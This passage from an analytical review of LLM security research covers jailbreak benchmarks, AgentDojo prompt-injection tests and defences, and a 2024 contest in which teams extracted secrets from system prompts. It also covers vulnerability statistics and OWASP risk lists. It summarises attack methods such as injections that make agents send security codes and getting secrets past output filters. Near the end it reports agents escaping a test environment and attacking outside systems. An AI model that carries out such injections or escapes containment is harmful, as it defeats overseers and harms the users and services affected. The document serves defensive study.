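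StrongREJECT's small average overestimate is a little surprising, because the version of its instructions in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tells the judge to choose the higher rating when unsure.

The researchers then asked why so many jailbreaks overcame refusals but produced useless answers. They applied the 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which would answer without them, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to make the answers worse. Some attacks that look successful therefore pose little danger. But this is only limited reassurance, because the 0.95 average for the best jailbreak on each request came from StrongREJECT's own judge.

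### AgentDojo

Jailbreak benchmarks judge text, but an injected agent does its harm by acting. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated applications in which an agent can send emails, move money and book hotels. The earlier sections cited this benchmark often because it became the usual test for defences against prompt injection. It has four environments:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
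|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and an attacker plants text in the user's data to make the agent send a security code to a stranger. The benchmark places the injection in material the agent has to read for the task. Ordinary code then checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. An LLM judge would be risky because a good injection might fool it too.

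The first results came from a single generic injection aimed at agents without any added defence:

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

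More capable models were generally easier to attack, probably because a weak model that falls for the injection also fails at the attacker's task. Claude 3 Opus was an exception, with nearly the same ability as GPT-4o and a quarter of its attack success rate. Success rates also varied widely by setting. In the Slack environment, where attackers control much of what the agent reads, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time. Attackers never fully achieved one travel goal, which required two unrelated harmful actions.

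Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues then added defences to GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Classifier that stops the agent if it detects an injection | 21.1% | 8% |
| Letting the agent use only tools chosen in advance | 56.3% | 7.5% |

The paper gives the attack success rate without defences as both 47.7% and 57.7% for what appears to be the same attack, so the exact size of each improvement is uncertain, though the ranking of the defences is clear enough. The classifier stopped most attacks but raised so many false alarms that the agent was hardly usable. Repeating the request helped the agent even when there was no attack, and it then completed 85.5% of tasks, but the researchers doubted that this defence would withstand an adaptive attack.

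Choosing tools in advance was the most effective defence overall, with an average attack success rate of 7.5%. But in 17% of the test cases, the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's. An attacker who knew about this defence would concentrate on those cases, so the average understates how often they could succeed.

The researchers intended AgentDojo as a framework for others to extend with stronger attacks. They warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any one attack without being robust. Many later papers still used the supplied attacks as a fixed test. By June 2026 the benchmark had grown to more than 900 test cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

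AgentDojo may now be too easy for defences to do well on. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes two simple filters, one on what the agent sends to its tools and one on what comes back. On AgentDojo and three other public benchmarks, the filters either stopped every attack or had the lowest attack success rate of any defence compared. These results led the researchers to examine the benchmarks, where they found flawed measures of success and programming errors that kept agents from completing their tasks. They published corrections for two of the four, including AgentDojo.

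### A contest between defenders and attackers

A competition at the 2024 IEEE conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) tested defences against people trying to break them. Its organisers, Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024). They put a secret of six letters and digits in a model's system prompt. Teams first built defences to stop the model from revealing the secret, then tried to extract the secrets protected by other teams' defences.

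A defence had up to three parts: extra text in the system prompt, a short program that filtered the output, and an LLM that filtered the output. The underlying models were GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each defence had to pass a test showing that the model was still useful for ordinary requests, which ruled out refusing everything. Of the 163 registered teams, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences, and 44 of these were accepted.

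Attackers could first practise on each defence with a random secret. For the scored part, the secret was fixed and they had ten guesses. A correct guess earned 1,050 points, minus 50 for each chat the team had used. The first teams to break a defence got a bonus, and each break reduced the defence's value by 15%. The scoring rewarded attackers for breaking hard defences with few attempts.

Teams broke each of the 44 defences at least once. The record contains 137,063 chats by 65 teams, and 35 of those teams extracted at least one secret. Only 5,461 chats (4%) succeeded, but the success rate rises to 51% (610 of 1,186) when all of a team's chats against one defence are counted as a single attempt.

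The three best defending teams all put decoy secrets in the system prompt, so that an attack that extracted a string would probably extract the wrong one. Two of these teams were also among the three best attackers. The organisers report that participants often guessed, correctly, that other teams' defences would resemble their own. Attacks based on these guesses broke defences that had resisted simple attacks.

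Attackers also succeeded more often in longer conversations. About 15% of successful chats contained four or more messages from the attacker, compared with about 6% of unsuccessful ones. The published figures imply success rates of roughly 3% for single-message chats and nearly 10% for those with at least four messages. Some of that difference may come from attackers continuing when a conversation was going well. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with only one message per attack are inadequate.

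The organisers' strongest warning is about filters. Defenders knew the exact six characters to look for, but attackers still got them past the filters in altered form. A company that wants to block something vaguer, such as help with misinformation or another customer's data, has a harder job. Filters could also leak information, because a reply sometimes changed when it contained the real secret, which let a team check a guess without using one of its ten. The organisers thought decoys were worth developing because they make the attacker's work harder without requiring the model to be reliable, though attackers who recognised fixed decoys could get around them.

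The contest covered one narrow task on models that were already ageing. It excluded the most obvious protection, keeping the secret out of the prompt, and didn't test retrained models or limits on tools. Its results are strong evidence against relying on prompts and output filters to keep a secret, and weaker evidence about other defences.

### A hundred tries at one per cent

The contest's figures of 4% and 51% come from the same attacks, and repeated attempts account for the difference. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

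$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). With 299 attempts, the chance is 95%. To keep the attacker's overall chance at 1% over 100 attempts, a defence would have to limit the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If a model always picks its most likely token, sending the same email a hundred times gives the same result a hundred times. Success rates also differ between targets. An average rate of 1% could mean that one assistant in a hundred always falls for the attack and the others never do. Then a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen assistant still have only a 1% chance of producing a success. If success rates vary between targets but stay constant for each one, applying the formula to the average rate overstates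 the attacker's chances.

Teams in the contest made an average of about 116 chats per pairing. They succeeded in 4% of chats and 51% of pairings. If every pairing had received 116 independent attempts, each with a 4% chance of success, about 99% of pairings would have succeeded. The real figure was lower because some defences were much harder to break than others, some teams were much better, and the chats were unevenly spread.

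Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, so it is only a rough guide. A developer who wants to know the risk from a hundred attempts should test with a hundred attempts.

### Are newer models harder to break?

The clearest like-for-like comparison comes from Hong and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Connecticut and have no stake in the models. They ran the same 16 jailbreaks and the same 100 harmful requests against two OpenAI models released about eight months apart in 2025, with the same judge:

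| Measure | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Average over 16 jailbreaks | 38.9% | 4.7% |
| Most successful jailbreak | 94.0% | 41.8% |

The average fell by almost nine-tenths, but the maximum fell by only about half. The attacks were all published methods, and OpenAI may have trained the newer model to resist some of them, so part of the improvement could be because defences tend to work better against known attacks. The most successful attack against GPT-5.2 searches for a wording that works, while most of the attacks that rewrite a prompt in a fixed way had almost no effect. The test covered only single-message attacks.

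Progress varied by developer. Across the six hosted models in the study, the average success rate ranged from 4.7% to 49.2% (DeepSeek-V3).

The time experts need to break a model is a better measure of its resistance to adaptive attacks, because experts can change their approach as they test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from several companies, reported such times in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its testers took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

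A fortyfold increase is large, but it comes from tests of two models in the field that companies guard most heavily. Seven hours would deter a curious user but is less than a working day for a professional. Anthropic's bounty tests of successive filters also suggest improvement, but the company was testing its own product.

Some developers now publish prompt injection success rates by number of attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark reported in Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, about a third of the time within ten and about 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the rate within a hundred would have been about 99%, so some targets evidently resisted every attack in the set.

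## Are new vulnerabilities being found faster or more slowly?

Experts now take longer to break leading models than they did in 2024, but people report flaws in LLM-related software much faster, and the pace jumped in 2026. New kinds of flaw seem to be appearing more slowly, although the evidence is thin. Only a handful of the reported flaws in AI software have led to known attacks.

Any one of these numbers can rise while the others stay flat. The number of flaws reported depends mainly on how much software exists and how hard people search it. Researchers recorded 41 flaws in PaddlePaddle, for example, but none revealed a new way to attack an AI system. A new class of flaw gives attackers a new method, and developers may have to redesign their products because of it, as they did after Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023. Incidents with harm show what attackers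 do with the flaws. In the ShadowRay campaign, attackers used a single disputed flaw for months to take over servers.

### The published counts

YesWeHack's *CVE surge* (2025) gives the CVE totals for all software in 2023 and 2024, taken from a public project run by the researcher Jerry Gamblin. The preprint *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), by Lbath, Suri and colleagues from NIST and the universities of Grenoble and Maryland, counts the CVE records for 2025 and 2026.

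Any count of flaws in AI software depends on which records qualify. The security company TrendAI selected records by keyword and had an LLM check them (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*). Maugeri used a group of LLM agents to classify the records (*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, 2025). Moia, Meneses and Sanz chose 93 LLM-related libraries from the projects listed on huntr and collected the libraries' CVEs (*An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes*). Jordan searched the US national database for flaws in AI frameworks and products built directly on them (*State of AI Vulnerability 2025*). Wallarm, which sells API protection, publishes its own count, as do Kaspersky (*Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026*) and Google Threat Intelligence Group (*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, 2026).

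| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| YesWeHack | All CVE records | 2023 | 28,818 |
| | | 2024 | 40,009 |
| Lbath and colleagues | All CVE records | January–October 2025 | 39,638 |
| | | January–October 2026 | 89,749 |
| Girnus and colleagues | AI systems, including graphics chips | 2018–2025 | 6,086 |
| | | 2023 | 692 |
| | | 2024 | 1,583 |
| | | 2025 | 2,130 |
| Wallarm | "AI-related" flaws | 2024 | 439 |
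| | | 2025 | 2,185 |
| Jordan | Flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations | 2024 | 4 |
| | | Part of 2025 | 13 |
| Moia and colleagues | 93 LLM-related libraries | 2019–2024 | 719 |
| Maugeri | Records relevant to AI | 2021–2025 | About 2,000 |
| Kaspersky | AI and LLM services and tools | 2025, by quarter | 52, 67, 81, 93 |
| | | First two quarters of 2026 | 589, 935 |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | AI-related software | January 2025–August 2026 | 2,076, over 1,500 of them in 2026 |

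### How definitions change the figure for 2024

For 2024 alone, the counts range from 4 to 1,583. Wallarm's 439 is about 110 times Jordan's figure, and TrendAI's is nearly 400 times.

TrendAI's count is the largest because it includes hardware. Just over half of its 6,086 records concern graphics chips, their drivers and related software, and a flaw in a graphics driver can affect people who only play games. For LLM tools and applications, TrendAI has 419 records for 2024, which happens to be close to Wallarm's total.

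The four flaws Jordan lists are all prompt injections, in LangChain, Vanna.AI, PandasAI and the code editor Cursor. The list looks incomplete even by its own rule. It includes two BentoML flaws for 2025 but none for 2024, although people reported some that year, including one with a severity score of 9.8.

Jordan objects that Wallarm counts almost any problem near an application programming interface (API), which programs use to call one another, as an AI vulnerability. Wallarm's own figures give this some support. According to Security Magazine's *Report finds 1,025% rise in AI vulnerabilities, many tied to APIs* (2025), 99% of the 439 AI flaws in 2024 were directly linked to APIs. Security Boulevard's *Report Surfaces Higher Correlation Between API and AI Security* (2026) gives the share for 2025 as 786 of 2,185, or 36%. It seems more likely that Wallarm widened its definition than that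 AI flaws changed character within a year. The flaws linked to APIs rose 81%, from about 435 to 786, while Wallarm advertises a 398% rise in all AI vulnerabilities.

Press reports also disagree about how much Wallarm's count rose in 2024. Security Magazine gives 1,025%, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Surge Drives Record 1205% Increase in API Vulnerabilities* gives 1,205%. The lower figure implies 39 flaws in 2023, while the higher one implies 33.6, which is not a whole number, so someone probably swapped two digits. Both percentages are large mainly because the 2023 count was small.

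Similar methods can also produce different counts. Girnus and colleagues at TrendAI used LLMs to sort CVE records, as did Maugeri, but the TrendAI team found 5,513 that concerned AI for 2021 to 2025, nearly three times as many as Maugeri. Much of the gap is probably because TrendAI counted vulnerabilities in graphics chips.

Comparing one organisation's figure for 2024 with another's for 2025 is therefore close to meaningless, and it is safer to follow a single series. The number of reports in TrendAI's series grew by 129% in 2024 and by 35% in 2025. Hardware accounts for part of the slowdown, since reports about it rose by only 22% in 2025, while reports about LLM tools and applications rose by 80%, from 419 to 756.

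Growth sped up again in 2026. Kaspersky's count increased more than sixfold from one quarter to the next, abruptly enough to suggest that the company also changed what it collects. Kaspersky combines several databases and warns that it revises its older figures. But Google's count also rose about fourfold, from fewer than 50 flaws a month in 2025 to more than 187 a month in the first eight months of 2026, while the total number of CVE records a little more than doubled. TrendAI's January 2026 forecast of between 2,800 and 3,600 AI flaws for the year, at most 69% more than in 2025, now looks low.

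### Two studies in which reports peak in 2021

Some researchers have found the opposite pattern. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, identified the Python packages used by 52 open-source LLMs and collected 890 flaws in those packages. Reports rose from 78 in 2020 to 239 in 2021 and then declined. Moia and colleagues' quarterly figures follow the same pattern, adding up to 213 in 2021, 192 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 121 in 2024.

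Most of this peak comes from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, which accounts for 200 of the 239 flaws that Liu and colleagues found for 2021. One TensorFlow release fixed 117 minor flaws. Girnus and colleagues, whose count also jumped that year, attribute the rise to Google's security audits of TensorFlow.

Moia and colleagues nevertheless report an upward trend. They used the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of quarters and checks whether the later count is higher. Among the 276 pairs, rises outnumbered falls by 91, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only 2.6% of the time. But the result depends heavily on the very low counts of 2019 and early 2020. If the comparison starts in the third quarter of 2021, just after the peak, falls outnumber rises by 25 among 91 pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

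The later decline is also uncertain. Moia and colleagues collected their data in November 2024 and left out every record that the US database had not finished analysing, which would mostly have removed recent flaws. Liu and colleagues found that half of the flaws were publicly disclosed more than 56.2 months after the package's first affected version. At that pace, half of the flaws introduced in the rush of 2023 would still be undisclosed in late 2027.

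Both studies are better evidence about older machine-learning packages than about LLM applications, where much of the later growth took place. Liu and colleagues also found that the number of packages with reported flaws kept rising after 2021, while the number of flaws fell.

### More products, more searchers and new paperwork

New products account for some of the growth. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, became popular in 2025. Girnus and colleagues counted no flaws in MCP servers in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Their count for agents rose from 74 to 263 over the same period. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that half of the AI flaws Google counted in 2026 were in frameworks that coordinate agents. These counts are not adjusted for the number of products or lines of code, so they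 cannot show whether a typical product has become less secure.

More people are also searching. Moia and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.29, between a library's number of CVEs and its lines of code. The correlation with how often programmers had copied the library to work on it, a sign of popularity, was 0.85. Popular libraries may have more flaws because more people change them, but they also attract more researchers. Bounties add to this effect, and the bounty platform huntr alone supplied about two-thirds of the records in the study of 529 flaws from 2023 and 2024. In May 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for AI infrastructure. Girnus and colleagues, whose company runs the contest, expected this to bring more reports, as every earlier new category had.

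A change in procedure can raise the count of vulnerabilities even if nobody searches any harder. In February 2024 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began to issue their own CVE numbers. YesWeHack reports that they issued 4,325 that year, equal to 39% of the growth in all CVE records. Some of those flaws would have received numbers anyway, so the change accounts for less than 39% of the growth, but probably still a good part of it. Google also warns that automatic numbering can inflate the totals. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte* gives Google's example of about 5,000 Linux kernel records, for which Google saw no attacks that began before a fix existed.

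A single project can also distort a series. Kaspersky reports that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, had more than 200 CVEs in the second quarter of 2026. If all of these are among the 935 AI flaws Kaspersky counted, OpenClaw makes up over a fifth of the total. The other 700 or so are still more than seven times the figure for the last quarter of 2025, so OpenClaw alone does not account for the jump.

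### AI systems that find bugs

LLM agents can now search code for flaws with little or no human help. In 2024, Google's agent Big Sleep reported previously unknown flaws in real software. Lbath and colleagues found good evidence that, by October 2025, agents could, without human help, find flaws in real software, prove that they were genuine and repair them. Such agents were too new to explain much of the growth in 2024, but they could explain a large part of the growth in 2026.

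Lbath and colleagues found 268 CVE records for 2025 that name an AI system as the finder, and 2,290 for the first ten months of 2026. This more than eightfold increase accounts for only about 4% of the growth in all records between the two years. The true share must be higher, because 57% of the records for 2026 name no finder, and a person who used an LLM may mention only themselves. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* also reports that cloud companies often fix flaws that AI has found in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

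Since the direct count covers so little, the case for AI as the main cause rests on four changes that Lbath and colleagues observed in 2026:

- **Companies reported far more flaws in their own software.** They published 2.8 times as many of these records as a year earlier, whereas no year between 2019 and 2025 had brought more than a 1.3-fold increase. Records from outside bodies increased 1.6-fold. Companies had always had access to their own code, so something must have made searching it much easier.
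- **Newcomers found more flaws.** The number of named finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326. People or teams without an earlier credit received 70% of the credits, compared with 51% in 2025.
- **Old bugs came to light.** From July to October, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025, where the age of the code is known. Human experts and ordinary tools had missed these flaws for a decade.
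- **The rise was broad.** It covered every class of flaw and about two-thirds of the largest organisations that issue CVE numbers.

AI-assisted searching is the most plausible main cause of the increase in 2026, although nobody can yet say how much of the increase it explains. Any one of these signs could have another cause. A company can decide to publish small flaws it used to fix quietly, and six organisations account for two-thirds of the growth. But a change in how one company reports flaws would not bring thousands of newcomers into the field or uncover serious bugs in decade-old code.

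This evidence covers all software, so it applies less directly to LLM software, for which no one has published a comparable breakdown. Kaspersky says AI tools are the main reason for the growth in recorded flaws, and that they also write code of uneven quality, which creates more flaws to find. Uneven code might be especially common in new AI products, whose developers probably use such tools heavily, but Kaspersky gives no figures for this.

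AI may also be changing which flaws people find. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* reports that, in Google's data, half of the flaws AI had probably found let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks much of the difference arises because researchers point their AI agents at important infrastructure. Lbath and colleagues found no difference in severity when they compared records naming an AI finder with other records from the same organisations, which supports Google's explanation.

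Some forecasters expect the surge to end once AI systems have gone through existing code. That would happen if flaws are scarce, but perhaps not if they are plentiful. So far, the share of old bugs among new reports has risen by six to nine percentage points where the bugs' age is known, which suggests that the supply has not run out. However, ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Anthropic as seeing more cases in which two parties find the same bug. This may mean that fewer flaws are left, but searchers who use similar models would tend to find the same flaws even if many remained.

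Repairs have not kept up everywhere. According to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports directly to outside maintainers by November 2026, and the maintainers had fixed 165 (5%). Google's Big Sleep sent 87 carefully selected reports, and maintainers fixed 82. Most reports sent in bulk went unfixed even before LLMs, but AI can now produce far more of them.

### Few known attacks

Vulnerabilities are being reported much faster, but attacks have not risen as much. Help Net Security reports that Google saw attackers exploit 141 vulnerabilities of all kinds in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, which raised the monthly average by about two-thirds. Only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 were among those exploited. Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in how soon attacks follow disclosure. In the US government's catalogue of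 exploited flaws, the median delay was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026.

AI software seems to follow the same pattern. At the overall rate, attackers would have exploited three or four of the 1,500 AI flaws that Google counted for 2026, and Google has confirmed a handful of exploited AI flaws since January 2025. These include flaws in LiteLLM, which passes requests to different models, and Langflow, a tool for building agents. Kaspersky says the exploitation of a Langflow flaw was one of the first attacks on AI technology by an organised hacking group. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google had not seen anyone attack AI infrastructure through a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

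These figures leave out most of the harm that a prompt injection could do. If someone steals a user's email through a hosted assistant, the theft may not appear in a catalogue of exploited CVEs, because the flaw may never have received a CVE number. Jailbreaks are missing for the same reason. No public data series shows whether harm from prompt injections or jailbreaks has increased since 2024.

### OWASP's ranked lists

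The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to LLM applications. It released one edition in November 2024 and the next on 4 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order:

| Risk | Rank in 2024 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
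| Excessive agency (an agent has more power than it needs) | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain risks | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (users can run up large computing costs) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (called system prompt leakage in 2024) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in document search) | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling (software trusts what the model writes) | 5 | 10 |

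Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected 7,714 records of what it calls incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. The records came from public vulnerability databases, so many describe a reported flaw without showing that it harmed anyone.

OWASP gave the incident data about 25% of the weight and the practitioners' vote about 75%. On a simple weighted average, with both scores running from 0 to 1, the result would be

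$$\text{score} = 0.25\,I + 0.75\,V,$$

where $I$ is the score for incidents and $V$ the score from the vote. A risk with the highest possible vote and no incidents would score 0.75. To overtake it, the risk with the most incidents would need a vote above 0.67. The vote therefore decides most of the order, and it put prompt injection first. Incidents alone would have left prompt injection outside the top ten.

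OWASP argues that the gap exists because developers already defend against prompt injection, so many of the flaws never become recorded incidents. Defences do stop some attacks, but they can't fully explain the gap, because attackers who adapt to the published defences usually get past them, and researchers regularly demonstrate injections in well-known products.

Record-keeping is a better explanation. The databases mostly contain flaws in software that customers install, while many prompt injections affect assistants that run on the vendor's servers. Slack, for instance, could fix Slack AI without customers installing anything. People may also file a flaw under the damage it did. The LangChain flaw on Jordan's list began with a prompt injection and ended with commands to a database, and two others on the list let an attacker run code. Someone choosing a single category could have placed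 all three under improper output handling.

Practitioners may also be overrating the danger. Prompt injection has topped every edition, it is easy to demonstrate, and people who sell protection against it have a reason to keep it prominent. If the danger is overrated, a low incident count would be accurate. Public vulnerability databases can't rule this out, because they would contain few prompt injections either way. Logs from companies that run assistants could help settle the question, but few companies publish them.

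### Are new classes appearing more slowly?

OWASP's list, which practitioners compile, has become more stable. The November 2024 edition, published about a year after the previous one, dropped model theft and added two categories, system prompt leakage and weaknesses in document search, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Nearly two years later, the 2026 edition kept the same ten categories, reordering eight and renaming one.

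The stability of OWASP's main list is weak evidence of a slowdown. The list has only ten places, so a new risk has to displace an old one. In December 2025, OWASP also published a separate list of ten risk categories for agents. Real Python says that some of these, such as goal hijacking and rogue agents, have no equivalent in a single exchange with a model. The main list would have looked much less stable if OWASP had added the agent risks to it.

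Researchers' disclosures follow the same pattern as the main list. Since the long-input jailbreaks and persistent injections of 2024, many of the best-known disclosures have reported a known weakness in another product, as with Gemini's memory and Superhuman AI.

The number of new vulnerability classes after 2023 could range from hardly any to several each year, depending on how finely one divides them. Memory attacks, for example, could count as a new class or as indirect prompt injection in which the injected text is stored in memory.

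Researchers may also miss classes of vulnerability that they aren't looking for. Maugeri compared AI-related CVE records with NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and found that some types of attack hardly appeared. These types might be uncommon in practice or hard to describe in a CVE record. About two-thirds of the records described ordinary software flaws, and only a third involved attacks on the behaviour of AI. People began to disclose more of these attacks in 2024.

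New model abilities can also create new classes of vulnerability, as memory and long inputs did. Lbath and colleagues note that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Attacks like these have no obvious place in a taxonomy built around outsiders attacking a model. One event doesn't establish a rate, and no one keeps a dated list of vulnerability classes with a fixed rule for what counts as new.
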